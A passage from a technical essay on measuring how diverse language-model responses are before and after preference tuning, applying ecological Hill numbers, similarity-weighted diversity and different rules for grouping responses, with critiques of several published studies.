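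These figures are average similarities, not effective numbers, and it is hard to judge how high they are without a human comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* gives a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses, but only as a guide to the scale, since most such pairs answer different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reanalysed many of the original responses and found that answers to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differed, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than a comparison with unrelated responses suggests. The figure of eight models is also ambiguous, because 50 responses drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models.

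The critique collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and used a language model to label what each response compared time to. Of the 617 responses that used one metaphor, 85% compared time to a river, and the effective number of metaphors pooled across all 15 models was 1.86 at order 1. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity, so a pool of human responses might be concentrated too.

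### Comparisons that include people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) adds the missing human answers and compares them with answers from 23 models in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 within a model, 0.750 between models and 0.657 between people answering the same prompts. Switching models therefore closes about half of the gap between one model and a group of people, at least on this scale. Pairs of models were more alike than pairs of people in every language except Basque.

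Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested the objection about multiple models more directly by giving standard creativity tests to seven models from different developers and to 102 people. The tests involved listing unusual uses for an everyday object, writing a chain of associated words, and naming ten unrelated words. The table gives the average distance between two participants' answers, so higher figures mean more variety.

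| Test | Different models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses, full lists | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Unusual uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

People gave more varied answers than the models on every test. In the first two rows, restricting the comparison to single words cut the gap by about half, which shows how much the form of an answer matters. Sharing a developer made little difference. In a separate comparison, the average distance was 0.441 among five Llama models and 0.445 among the unrelated models.

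Counting exact answers avoids the uncertainties of similarity scores. *The One-Word Census* compared each model's most frequent answer in 14 categories, such as trees or fruit, with people's first answers. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people. This is strong evidence that the models' most frequent answers coincide, although the people were listing as many examples as they could while the models had to give only one. Models that don't give the most common answer often give the same second choice. When asked for a condiment, the models usually said ketchup, and 91% of the other answers were mustard.

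*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports collision probabilities between different models in simple games. When players only had to pick an answer, pairs of people matched 14% of the time and pairs of models substantially more often. When players were trying to match, models succeeded 52% of the time and people 31%, so shared favourites can be an advantage. Models told to avoid matching still matched 8% of the time, more often than people did.

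Models can agree with one another without agreeing with people. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models choosing the important sentences in a text agreed with one another several times more than with human readers. A researcher who simulates a population with several models may therefore get much the same wrong answer from each.

Whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared models from 2024 and 2026 on 25 measures of text. Responses from the same model became significantly more alike on 17 of them. The distance in overall meaning between models fell by 10%, but their differences in vocabulary and conversational habits grew, which would matter little to a user who wants a new idea.

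### Where models start to agree

None of these comparisons between finished models shows whether preference tuning made them alike. *The One-Word Census* offers some evidence in its stage-by-stage results for three open model lines. The table shows how often their answers matched the most common answer among the 105 finished models.

| Model line | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
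| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Some of the large change at SFT comes from the base model learning to answer in one word. On these short questions, preference tuning did little to make the models' answers more alike. DPO added 4 and 6 points in the two Olmo lines and subtracted 3 in Tulu 3, where the answers became slightly less alike.

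## Which order of diversity to report

The same training can raise a model's Hill number at one order and lower it at another. Suppose a model gives ten types of answer with equal probability before tuning. After tuning, one type has a probability of 50% and fifty others have 1% each.

| Order | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 51 | +410% |
| 1 | 10 | 14.1 | +41% |
| 2 | 10 | 3.9 | −61% |
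| infinity | 10 | 2 | −80% |

All four rows are correct. The tuned model can give five times as many types of answer, but the chance that two users get the same type has risen from 10% to 25.5%. The two diversity profiles cross at an order of about 1.2, so a study would report a gain at order 1 and a loss at order 2.

The results differ because every order above 1 limits how much rare types can contribute. If one type has a share of 0.5, the sum of squared proportions is at least 0.25, so the order-2 value cannot exceed 4, however many other types there are. The order-1 value has no such limit. If 5,000 types shared the other half of the probability instead of fifty, the order-1 value would rise from 14.1 to 141, while the order-2 value would rise only from 3.92 to just under 4.

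Counting types in a small sample can also lead to a different conclusion from order 0. Leinster and Cobbold show that the expected number of types in m draws depends only on the Hill numbers of orders 2 to m. For two draws, it is 2 minus the collision probability. In the example above, ten responses would contain 6.5 types on average before tuning and 5.8 afterwards, while a hundred would contain 10.0 before and 32.7 afterwards. Small-sample counts mostly reflect a model's common answers, so a study that counted clusters in ten responses would find a loss even though the model's richness had risen fivefold.

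### Dominance and the loss of rare answers

People use "collapse" to mean either that a model stops giving its rare answers or that one answer becomes much more common than the rest. The table gives an example of each. In the first, a model starts with ten types of answer at 9% each and a hundred at 0.1% each, then loses the hundred rare types, leaving the ten common types at 10% each. In the second, it starts with ten equally common types, then one rises to 55% and the other nine fall to 5% each.

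| Order | Rare answers disappear | One answer takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 to 10 (−91%) | 10 to 10 (no change) |
| 1 | 17.4 to 10 (−43%) | 10 to 5.3 (−47%) |
| 2 | 12.3 to 10 (−19%) | 10 to 3.1 (−69%) |
| infinity | 11.1 to 10 (−10%) | 10 to 1.8 (−82%) |

Order 0 is the most sensitive to the loss of rare answers and does not change in the takeover. Orders 2 and infinity respond mainly to the takeover. Order 1 falls by similar amounts in both cases, so it would detect either change but not distinguish between them. A researcher could tell which had happened by comparing order 0 with order 2.

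The right order therefore depends partly on which change researchers suspect. Sharpening by typicality bias leaves the richness of the full distribution unchanged, so order 2 is a better test of it than order 0. But if researchers worry that tuning removes unusual opinions or ideas, order 2 could miss most of the loss. The hundred rare answers in the first example made up a tenth of all responses, and losing them all lowered the order-2 value by less than a fifth.

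### When profiles cross

Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting the whole profile, because one or two values can hide a disagreement like the one in the first example. They illustrate this with a Caribbean coral reef where surveyed richness fell by three species between 1996 and 2005. But the two years' profiles cross at an order of about 0.3, and at every order from 1 upwards the 2005 community had two to three more effective species. The reef had lost some species while the rest had become more evenly represented.

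The order at which two profiles cross affects which community each measure ranks as more diverse. For one group of butterflies in an Ecuadorian rainforest, the profiles of the canopy and the lower forest cross at an order of about 3.1. The lower forest is therefore more diverse by all the usual measures except order infinity, which ranks the canopy slightly higher. Crossings are also common. Among 16 sites on the Norwegian seabed, at least 53 of the 120 pairs of profiles cross.

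The choice of order can also affect conclusions about the effects of diversity. *Biodiversity-ecosystem function relationships change in sign and magnitude* (2022) reports that the relationship between a community's diversity and its ecosystem function can be positive at one order and negative at another.

Nobody has counted how often diversity profiles cross for language models, but they do cross in the earlier example of 20 responses from a base model and a tuned model. Among valid responses, the tuned model had more types and a higher order-1 value (4.17 against 3.79), but a lower order-2 value. Part of the dispute over whether preference tuning reduces useful diversity may therefore come from the choice of order.

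If one model's profile is above the other's at every order, Shannon entropy, the Gini–Simpson index and the other usual measures all give the same ranking, because each increases with a Hill number of some order. Leinster and Cobbold say the community with the higher profile can then simply be called "more diverse". The size of the difference still depends on the order, as the table of the two kinds of collapse shows.

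If tuning only moves a little probability from a rarer type to a more common one, the profiles before and after tuning cannot cross. For orders above 1, p^q rises more steeply as p grows, so the more common type's term gains more than the rarer type's term loses. The sum of p^q therefore rises, and because the exponent 1/(1−q) is negative, the Hill number falls. For orders between 0 and 1, p^q rises less steeply as p grows, so the sum falls, and because the exponent is positive, the Hill number also falls. Richness changes only if the rarer type disappears.

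Sharpening is a series of such transfers, because it increases the ratio of any larger share to any smaller one. Typicality bias alone therefore cannot raise diversity at any order if each type is a single text. The profiles can cross only if tuning also has another effect, such as introducing new answers or evening out the shares of the less common ones.

### What Liu's entropies add

Researchers can sometimes recover Hill numbers of other orders from published figures. Liu reports the average entropy of the clusters for each question as well as the number of clusters. The entropy of ten responses is at most ln 10, or 2.303 nats (3.322 bits). The base models average more than nine clusters, which would give over 3 bits, so their reported entropies of about 2.2 must be in nats. Exponentiating these entropies gives Hill numbers of order 1.

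Qwen3-14B's mean entropy was 2.158 in the base version and 0.832 in the instruct version, equivalent to about 8.7 and 2.3 effective clusters. This is a 3.8-fold fall, while the mean number of clusters fell only 2.6-fold. The larger fall at order 1 might seem to show that it detects more narrowing than a plain count because it also accounts for dominance.

But the two figures use different averages. The exponential of a mean entropy is the geometric mean of the questions' Hill numbers, while Liu's mean cluster count is an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean gives more weight to low values, and 28.5% of the instruct model's questions had only one cluster. The other questions averaged 4.6 clusters, so the geometric mean of all the instruct model's counts is at most 3.0. The base model's geometric mean is at least 8.7, because richness is never below the order-1 value. The geometric mean cluster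 count therefore fell at least 2.9-fold.

It could have fallen by as much as 4.0-fold if the instruct model's clusters were nearly equal in size on every question. The published averages are not enough to determine whether orders 0 and 1 give conflicting results for Qwen, but Liu's results for individual questions could be.

Jost argues that researchers should average entropies first and then convert the result to an effective number, because averaging effective numbers directly has no theoretical justification. At order 2, with every prompt weighted equally, this means averaging the collision probabilities and inverting the result, which gives the harmonic mean of the effective numbers. If a model has one effective answer on one prompt and nine on another, the arithmetic mean is 5, the geometric mean is 3 and the harmonic mean is 1.8. Jost's reasons concern how the diversity of separate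 communities relates to that of their total, which matters less when comparing two models on the same prompts. An arithmetic mean is defensible for that purpose, but a comparison between orders should use the same kind of average for both.

The conversion is more useful for the two model lines with intermediate stages. The table gives their order-1 values as geometric means over 200 questions.

| Model line | Base | After SFT | After later stages |
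|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 8.8 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Tulu 3 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

In Zephyr, the order-1 value fell by 14% at SFT and 12% at DPO, while the mean number of clusters fell by about 7% at each stage. Reporting order 1 therefore makes Zephyr's loss of diversity look larger, but it does not make DPO the main cause.

### What the most common answer reveals

Many papers report only the share of the most common answer. Fortier and colleagues found that Llama's base model compared time to a river in 87 of 100 metaphors when the prompt began like an assistant's reply. The other 13 may all have used the same image or each used a different one, and these two cases give the limits below.

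| Order | If the other 13 are alike | If the other 13 all differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 14 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.32 |
| infinity | 1.15 | 1.15 |

The share of the most common image alone nearly determines the order-2 value, but only because that image is so dominant. We can learn very little about richness from it. If the most common image had made up 39% of the metaphors, as it did on average after the researchers fine-tuned the model on the format, the order-2 value could have been anywhere from 2.8 to 6.3.

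In the experiment with example metaphors in the prompt, the base model's answers split 82 to 17 to 1 when the examples were well known. The Hill numbers are therefore 3 at order 0, 1.67 at order 1, 1.43 at order 2 and 1.22 at order infinity. With less conventional examples, the model used 28 images, and the most common had a share of 27%, so the Hill numbers fall from 28 at order 0 to 3.7 at order infinity.

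The lowest point of the second profile (3.7) is above the highest point of the first (3), so the second set of answers is more diverse at every order, whatever the shares of the other 27 images. This example compares two prompts, but the same shortcut works for a model before and after tuning. If one version's richness is below the other's order-infinity value, the profiles can't cross. Most real differences are smaller, so researchers usually need the full set of counts.

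### Arguments for order 1

Jost argues for order 1 because it weighs types exactly by their frequency. In the sum of p^q, an answer with a share of 10% counts as much as one with a share of 1% at order 0, and a hundred times as much at order 2. As the order approaches 1, the ratio approaches 10, which is the ratio of their frequencies. Relative to their frequency, rare types get more weight at orders below 1 and common types get more weight at orders above 1. Wright and colleagues chose order 1 for a similar reason, to balance frequent and rare claims.

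This makes order 1 a reasonable default, but whether it is neutral depends on how one reads the formula. Roswell (2021), in *How to address sampling issues in biodiversity measurement?*, treats Hill numbers as average rarity, as do Leinster and *A conceptual guide to measuring species diversity*, which is written for ecologists. *Estimating Mean Rarity*, a tutorial for the guide's companion software, MeanRarity, points out that on this reading every order weights types by their frequency, and only the kind of average changes. Order 1 uses the geometric mean, and the idea of average rarity gives no reason to consider it more neutral than the other means.

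Order 1 is also harder to explain to someone outside the field, because a statement like "the exponential of Shannon entropy is 2.3" does not describe anything a user would experience.

### Arguments for order 2

The Hill number of order 2 is the inverse of the collision probability, so it is the natural measure if the concern is that two students will hand in the same essay idea or that a user who asks again will get the same joke.

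The order-2 value is also less sensitive to mistakes about rare types. Suppose a model gives the same answer in all 100 responses, but a classifier wrongly puts five of them each in a separate type. Richness rises from 1 to 6 and the order-1 value to 1.32, but the order-2 value rises only to 1.11. *The community ecology perspective of omics data* recommends orders above 1 for molecular samples because choices in data processing mostly affect the rarest molecules. Small samples also miss rare types, which affects low-order values more.

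*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) applies order 2 to repeated requests for six numbers from 1 to 49. It calculates an effective number from how often each number appears, then compares it with 20,000 simulated sets of random tickets. It also reports the number of distinct tickets and the share of the most common ticket. These extra figures are necessary because a model that used only eight tickets, equally often and with no numbers in common, would have an effective number of 48 for the numbers but only 8 for the tickets.

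### When one number is enough

Morrison (2026), in *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity*, notes that of all possible diversity measures, only the Hill numbers satisfy the replication principle and five further conditions. Hill numbers of every order satisfy them, so these conditions don't determine which order to report.

Newman and Peres-Neto, in *From metrics to meaning*, conclude that "the choice of q is not a scientific decision". They imagine a biologist who can protect only one of two sites, one with more species and the other with a more even mix. Choosing an order means deciding what is worth protecting, and in their view no choice is right or wrong. That is true of diversity in general, but a narrower question can determine the order. For example, a company that wants to know how often two customers will receive the same slogan can find out from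 order 2 but not from order 0.

One number is enough when the question determines the order, or when the profiles don't cross and only the direction of the change matters. The claim that preference tuning reduces the number of distinct answers meets neither condition by itself, since it could mean that rare answers disappear or that one answer takes over. Leinster and Cobbold note that orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity usually indicate a profile's shape well, so a table of these four values before and after tuning would cover most cases.

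Publishing the number of responses of each type would be even better. Readers can calculate the whole profile from these counts, including the diversity at any order they prefer to the one reported. Leinster and Cobbold prove that two sets of proportions have the same profile only if they contain the same numbers, possibly arranged differently. For 100 responses to one prompt, there are rarely more than a few dozen counts.

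## Deciding when two responses are the same

When we count species, we assume that every individual belongs to exactly one species and that the species exist before the count begins. These assumptions work well enough for beeches and oaks, and for language model responses that have an obvious label, such as the pet each one recommends. They often fail for longer texts, and then the grouping method can change the effective number severalfold or determine whether tuning seems to raise or lower it.

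Suppose a model writes one story in which a lighthouse keeper finds a lost child, another in which a lighthouse keeper steals a boat, and a third in which a forest ranger finds a lost child. Grouping by setting puts the two lighthouse stories together, grouping by plot puts the two lost-child stories together, and grouping by both gives three types. Explanations are also hard to group, because a response that gives four reasons for a war may share two of them with one response and the other two with another. Wright and colleagues avoided this problem by counting claims instead of responses, but most studies assign each whole response to a single type.

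### When A matches B and B matches C

*NoveltyBench* gives five of GPT-4o's suggestions for naming a dappled-grey filly: Silvermist three times (once as two words), Luna Mist and Luna Cascade. If two names count as the same when they share an element, Silvermist matches Luna Mist and Luna Mist matches Luna Cascade, but Silvermist does not match Luna Cascade. The matching pairs alone therefore do not determine the types.

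One solution is chaining, or single linkage, which puts two responses in the same type if any series of matches connects them. That gives one type here. A stricter method, complete linkage, requires every pair within a type to match. That gives two types, and Luna Mist could go in either.

| Method | Responses in each type | Hill number of order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining | 5 | 1.00 |
| Strict, Luna Mist joins Silvermist | 4, 1 | 1.47 |
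| Strict, Luna Mist joins Luna Cascade | 3, 2 | 1.92 |
| Only identical names match | 3, 1, 1 | 2.27 |

With chaining, adding a response can also lower the number of types. If GPT-4o had suggested only Silvermist and Luna Cascade, there would be two types, and adding Luna Mist would merge them into one. Finding another tree in a forest can't lower the number of species found, and ecologists' estimates of unseen species depend on this.

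Ten responses make 45 pairs, but nine matches can be enough to link all ten in a chain. A question can then count as completely collapsed even though 80% of its pairs don't match under the rule.

The problem disappears if each response gets its own label and responses with the same label count as the same. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* labels each valid program with its list of outputs on the test inputs. If A's outputs equal B's and B's equal C's, A's must equal C's. Programs that differ only on untested inputs count as the same, so the method can miss some variety, a limitation the researchers accept. Stories and explanations rarely have such a label, so studies usually compare them in pairs.

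### Four ways to compare a pair

The simplest rule compares only spelling. Liu lists the pairs of adjacent characters in each response, then divides the number of pairs that two responses share by the number that appear in either. Two responses match if the result is at least 0.4, and chaining then forms the clusters. This rule can match answers that contradict each other and separate answers that agree. For a question about swallowing watermelon seeds, "It is safe" and "It is not safe" share 9 of 12 character pairs, a score of 0.75, so they match. "It is safe" and "No harm done" share none, so they do not match.

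Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in meaning with embeddings, which represent each response as a list of numbers. The similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Liu repeatedly merges the most similar clusters while the average similarity between their members is at least 0.85. Averaging makes long chains less likely. But an embedding reflects the topic as well as the answer, so different answers to one question can have similar embeddings, as happened in the reanalysis of the Artificial Hivemind responses.

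Mutual entailment is a stricter test. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two responses match if each entails the other. A good entailment classifier can separate "safe" from "not safe". It also separates "the seeds pass through harmlessly" from "the seeds pass through harmlessly and contain magnesium", because the first does not entail the second.

Liu checked the embedding clusters against this test. On 30 questions where the embedding rule had found a single cluster, an average of 19% of the response pairs entailed each other. On 20 questions with several clusters, the average was 9%. Liu's plausible explanation is that responses with the same main answer add different details. But the test cannot show how many of the other 81% of pairs on the single-cluster questions differed only in detail and how many gave different answers.

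### NoveltyBench's trained classifier

The remaining approach is to train a classifier on people's judgements. *NoveltyBench* does this, counting two responses as the same if a user who has seen one would not benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names, for example, count as the same. The researchers judged 1,100 pairs of model responses themselves, trained a classifier on 1,000 and tested it on the other 100. To group responses into types, they compare each new response with one randomly chosen member of each existing type. The response joins the first type that matches, or starts a new type if none does. The number of types can therefore depend on the order of the responses and on which members are chosen for comparison.

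The main text of *NoveltyBench* reports that the classifier agreed with people on 79% of the test pairs, but its appendix gives 71%. Both give an F1 score of 0.811, which accounts for both missed matches and false matches. With 100 pairs, that score is possible with 21 errors but not with 29, so 79% is probably correct. The classifier did better than several standard text similarity measures, including ones based on word overlap.

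An error rate of about a fifth can still distort the counts. If the classifier misjudged 20% of pairs at random, ten responses with the same content would form 2.0 types on average, and ten with completely different content would form only 5.5. Very repetitive and very varied models would look much more alike than they are. The real errors can't all be random in this way, because *NoveltyBench* found an average of 7.74 types in ten responses from Llama 3.2 1B. The classifier probably makes fewer mistakes when responses are clearly different.

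The benchmark covered 20 finished assistants from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o averaged 3.88 types in ten responses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2.76. Larger models tended to give fewer types. For example, Gemma 2 averaged 6.66 with 2 billion parameters and 4.03 with 27 billion. The benchmark did not include base models or intermediate checkpoints, so its results cannot be used to determine what preference tuning changed.

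To compare the models with people, eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts, and three leading models gave eight independent responses to each. The people gave more distinct answers, even though they all came from one institution. The models roughly matched them only when they were shown their earlier answers and asked for a different one. The classifier was trained on pairs of model responses, and many of the people's answers were just a word or two, so its measured accuracy may not apply to them. But some differences are obvious without a classifier. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, the eight people named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o responses printed in the paper recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid.

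### How much the rule changes the result

Liu applied two of these rules, character overlap and embeddings, to the same responses to 790 TruthfulQA questions. Ten responses from the instruct version of Qwen3-14B formed a single cluster on 40% of questions with character overlap and on 79% with embeddings. On 322 questions, the responses formed several clusters with character overlap (3.3 on average) but only one with embeddings.

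Liu concludes that the model was rewording the same answers, arguing that if the embedding threshold had merged different answers, character overlap would have given the same result. But an embedding rule that merged too much would also produce this disagreement between the two measures. Liu's watermelon question, where all ten responses had the same content, is better evidence, but a few examples cannot show how often the embedding rule was right.

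The results varied even more on the first 200 questions, where Liu also tried mutual entailment with three sizes of classifier.

| Rule | Questions with a single cluster | Mean clusters in ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.70 | 95.5% | not reported |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.85 | 71.5% | not reported |
| Character overlap of at least 0.4 | 28.5% | 3.58 |
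| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 18.0% | not reported |
| Mutual entailment, largest classifier | 9.0% | 4.68 |
| Mutual entailment, smallest classifier | 6.5% | 5.42 |
| Mutual entailment, medium classifier | 6.0% | 5.44 |

Liu is right that some questions collapse under every rule, but the measured rate of collapse ranges from 6% to 95.5% depending on the rule. Raising the embedding threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 reduces the rate by three quarters.

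Liu's reasons for setting the character-overlap threshold at 0.4 are also unreliable. The main text describes a curve on which the share of questions with a single cluster rises as the threshold gets stricter, from 28% at 0.3 to 40% at 0.4 and 55% at 0.5. This is impossible, because a stricter threshold can only remove matches and split clusters. In the appendix the share falls, as it should, from 59% at 0.2 to 28.7% at 0.6. The headline figure of 40% fits both trends, but the supposed bend in the rising curve cannot justify choosing 0.4.

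The choice of embedding model also matters. Liu used two of them to group Mistral 7B's responses to 50 questions. At a threshold of 0.85, one embedding model put all the responses to a question in a single cluster for 78% of the questions, and the other did so for 92%. At 0.90, the rates were 14% and 52%. The two models' cluster counts for each question had a correlation of only 0.033. Liu treats this as a sign that they confirm the collapse independently, but if both were detecting the same collapse, they should tend to agree on which questions it affects. Most questions had only one cluster at 0.85, which leaves little variation to correlate, so the low correlation doesn't prove that either embedding model is wrong, but it doesn't support them either.

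The choice of rule could change which models look collapsed. With character overlap at a threshold of 0.4, Mistral 7B's instruct model had a single cluster on 1.0% of 200 questions, the same rate as Qwen's base model. With either embedding model at a threshold of 0.85, Mistral's rate was above three quarters. But Liu's figures for Mistral are hard to reconcile. Another test, on 30 questions, gives a rate of 63% for character overlap at a threshold of 0.6, which is stricter and should have produced a lower rate. The responses in the two tests may have differed in length or some other setting.

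All of Liu's comparisons between base and tuned models used character overlap at 0.4. The fall in Qwen's cluster count is so large that it may well persist under other rules, but nobody has published that check. The small falls at each of Zephyr's training stages are much more vulnerable to a change of rule.

### Wording and meaning can move in opposite directions

Rules based on wording assume that responses with different words usually differ in content, but this assumption can fail after post-training. Karouzos and colleagues measured wording by counting the distinct sequences of one to five tokens across all 16 responses to a prompt, then dividing by the number expected if the tokens were random. On story prompts, this score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while the average distance in meaning between responses fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The table also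 shows the wording scores for two programming benchmarks.

| Checkpoint | Stories: wording | Stories: meaning | HumanEval: wording | MBPP: wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Think, after SFT | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Think, after DPO | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Think, finished | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
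| Instruct, after DPO | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Instruct, finished | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Some of the rise in the wording score for stories may come from less repetition within each story. The score counts repetition within a story as well as between stories, and base models sometimes get stuck repeating a passage. If a model wrote 16 completely different stories, each made up of one 100-word passage repeated five times, only a fifth of the word sequences would be new, so the score would be about 0.2, close to the base model's 0.23. A tuned model that stopped repeating itself would score much higher even if its stories had become more alike.

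Karouzos and colleagues also used an entailment classifier to score how far the responses contradicted one another. A score above 1 means more contradiction than entailment. For stories, the score hardly changed, from 1.16 in the base model to 1.12 in the finished Think model. They interpret this as evidence that the stories remained logically distinct. But the method matches sentences by position, comparing the first sentence of one story with the first sentence of another, so two tellings of the same plot could easily look unrelated if one had an extra sentence near the beginning.

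*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* tested the same contrast in the Llama and Tulu families. Stories were more varied in wording after DPO than after SFT (an effect size of 1.12) but more alike in content, as measured with a judge model (−1.61). DPO moved both scores in the same directions in both of Olmo's lines. Because the pattern appears in such different model families, it probably comes from the task, since one plot can be worded in many ways. A rule based on wording could therefore count more types of story after preference tuning even when there were fewer plots.

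The result for wording was the opposite in programs, where preference-tuned models used less varied wording (−0.83) and syntax (−1.30) than SFT models. The researchers measured variety of syntax by comparing the structure of the code after standardising variable names. The measure of content variety that also rewards validity rose. They therefore describe preference tuning as reducing variety in the form of programs but not in their content.

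That description does not hold for valid programs alone. Their variety of wording (−0.05) and syntax (−0.32) did not change significantly, but they duplicated one another's behaviour more often. Among valid programs, preference tuning therefore reduced variety of content more than variety of form. Much of the apparent loss of variety in form probably came from a drop in the number of invalid programs.

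The task does not fully explain the results for code, because the effect of DPO on wording also varied between model families. In Olmo's Instruct line, DPO made the wording of programs more varied on both benchmarks. In the Think line, it had little effect on one benchmark and made wording slightly more varied on the other. In the Llama and Tulu comparison, DPO made wording less varied (−0.63). But the Olmo models had to solve specified problems, while the other models could write any program that accepted the input. The share of invalid programs also differed, so these results can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of the prompts and the errors.

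The type of measure seems to matter less for valid programs. Embedding distance fell by about as much (−1.39) as the variety of behaviour when the programs were run (−1.31). Embedding distance therefore changed in the right direction in the one setting where an almost exact test was available. This gives some support for using embeddings to compare stories, although a story's plot is much harder to check than a program's output.

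### Do ecologists have the same problem?

Ecologists also disagree about where one species ends and another begins. *Ensatina* salamanders live in a ring around California's Central Valley. Neighbouring populations interbreed most of the way round, but the two forms that meet at the ends of the ring mostly do not. This is the same problem as in the Luna Mist example. Interbreeding can't define bacterial species at all, because bacteria reproduce by dividing. Microbiologists have often grouped DNA sequences that are at least 97% alike, while some newer methods count every distinct sequence separately. Ecologists can still compare the diversity of two soil samples by applying the same cut-off to both.

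The same defence works for language models if the rule makes equal errors before and after tuning. A rule that splits every type in half, for example, leaves the ratio of the two Hill numbers correct. Fertilising a field may change which bacteria live there, but it doesn't change how a laboratory compares their DNA. Tuning, however, changes the length, tone and wording of responses as well as their content, and all of these can affect whether two responses match. Suppose a base model recommends four pets equally often, each in one wording, and the tuned model recommends only two, each in three equally common wordings. The number of types rises from 4 to 6 if we count wordings but falls from 4 to 2 if we count pets.

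Microbiologists can also use one cut-off for a whole sample, but a sensible rule for text depends on the request, as Jain and colleagues argue. A single threshold for word overlap or embedding similarity is unlikely to suit both mathematics problems and stories.

### The minimum check

A study that claims tuning reduced the number of distinct responses should at least repeat the comparison with several rules and a range of thresholds. One rule should depend on wording and another on meaning, and any rule that compares pairs should be run with both chaining and strict grouping. This takes little extra work because researchers can regroup the responses they already have. Liu did much of this for a single instruct model, but studies need to test the ratio between the tuned model's diversity and its predecessor's.

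People should also judge a sample of pairs from each model separately. If a rule wrongly splits 10% of matching pairs from the base model and 30% from the tuned one, overall accuracy would hide an error that makes the tuned model look too varied. These judgements are a better basis for choosing a threshold than the shape of a curve.

If the effective number of answers falls under every reasonable rule for matching responses, the direction of the change is fairly certain, even if its size is uncertain. If diversity rises when responses are compared by wording but falls when they are compared by meaning, as in Olmo's stories, averaging the two results would be a mistake. For someone who wants a different bedtime story each night, the relevant result is the fall in diversity of meaning.

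## Measuring degrees of similarity instead of counting types

Every grouping rule treats two responses as either the same answer or different answers. The alternative is to give each pair a similarity between 0 and 1 and calculate an effective number from the similarities. This avoids having to decide whether Luna Mist belongs with Silvermist or with Luna Cascade, but it requires choosing a scale of similarity, which can make the same loss of diversity look large or small.

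### How ordinary an answer is

Leinster and Cobbold generalised Hill numbers in this way. Let Z_ij be the similarity between types i and j, where each type has a similarity of 1 to itself. The diversity of order q is

D_q = (Σ p_i (Zp)_i^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)), with (Zp)_i = Σ_j Z_ij p_j

The quantity (Zp)_i is the average similarity between type i and a response picked at random. Leinster and Cobbold call it the type's ordinariness. A type can be ordinary because it is common or because it resembles other common types.

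If different types have a similarity of 0, Z is the identity matrix, so (Zp)_i is p_i, each term in the sum becomes p_i^q, and the formula gives the Hill number. Ordinary Hill numbers therefore treat different types as having nothing in common. If a cat and a kitten count as two types, they are treated as being as different as a cat and a goldfish.

Of GPT-4o's five names for the filly, three were Silvermist, one was Luna Mist and one was Luna Cascade. If two names that share an element have a similarity of 0.5, the ordinariness of Silvermist is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. For Luna Mist it is 0.6, and for Luna Cascade 0.3.

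| Order | Hill number | Leinster–Cobbold diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 2.59 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.27 | 1.67 |
| infinity | 1.67 | 1.43 |

Luna Mist and Luna Cascade each appeared once, but Luna Cascade adds 0.67 to the order-0 value and Luna Mist adds only 0.33, because Luna Mist resembles both of the other names. For the same names, chaining and strict grouping gave order-2 values from 1.00 to 1.92.

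The measure also changes less when an over-strict judge splits one type into two similar ones. In an example from Leinster and Cobbold, three types have shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and someone splits the largest into two equal types. The Hill number of order infinity doubles, from 1.67 to 3.33. If the two new types have a similarity of 0.9, the Leinster–Cobbold value rises only to 1.75.

Accounting for similarity can reverse a comparison. For another group of butterflies from the Ecuadorian rainforest, the order-2 Hill number is 3.68 in the canopy and 3.21 in the lower forest. But 142 of the 196 canopy butterflies belong to a single genus, compared with 34 of the 82 in the lower forest. If species in the same genus have a similarity of 0.5, the values become 2.43 and 2.84, and the lower forest is more diverse. In the same way, a tuned model that writes many close variants of one plot could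 produce more types than its base model and still be less diverse.

The formula does not need types. At order 2, it is 1 divided by the average similarity of two individuals drawn at random with replacement, so each of n responses can count as its own type with a share of 1/n. Leinster and Cobbold used this approach to compare the gut bacteria of a lean child and an overweight mother directly from DNA. When they treated different DNA sequences as having nothing in common, the two profiles crossed near order 1, so the ranking depended on the order. With genetic similarities included, the child's bacteria were more diverse at every order, but both profiles lay between about 1.22 and 1.28 and no longer resembled a count of kinds of bacteria.

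### The Vendi Score

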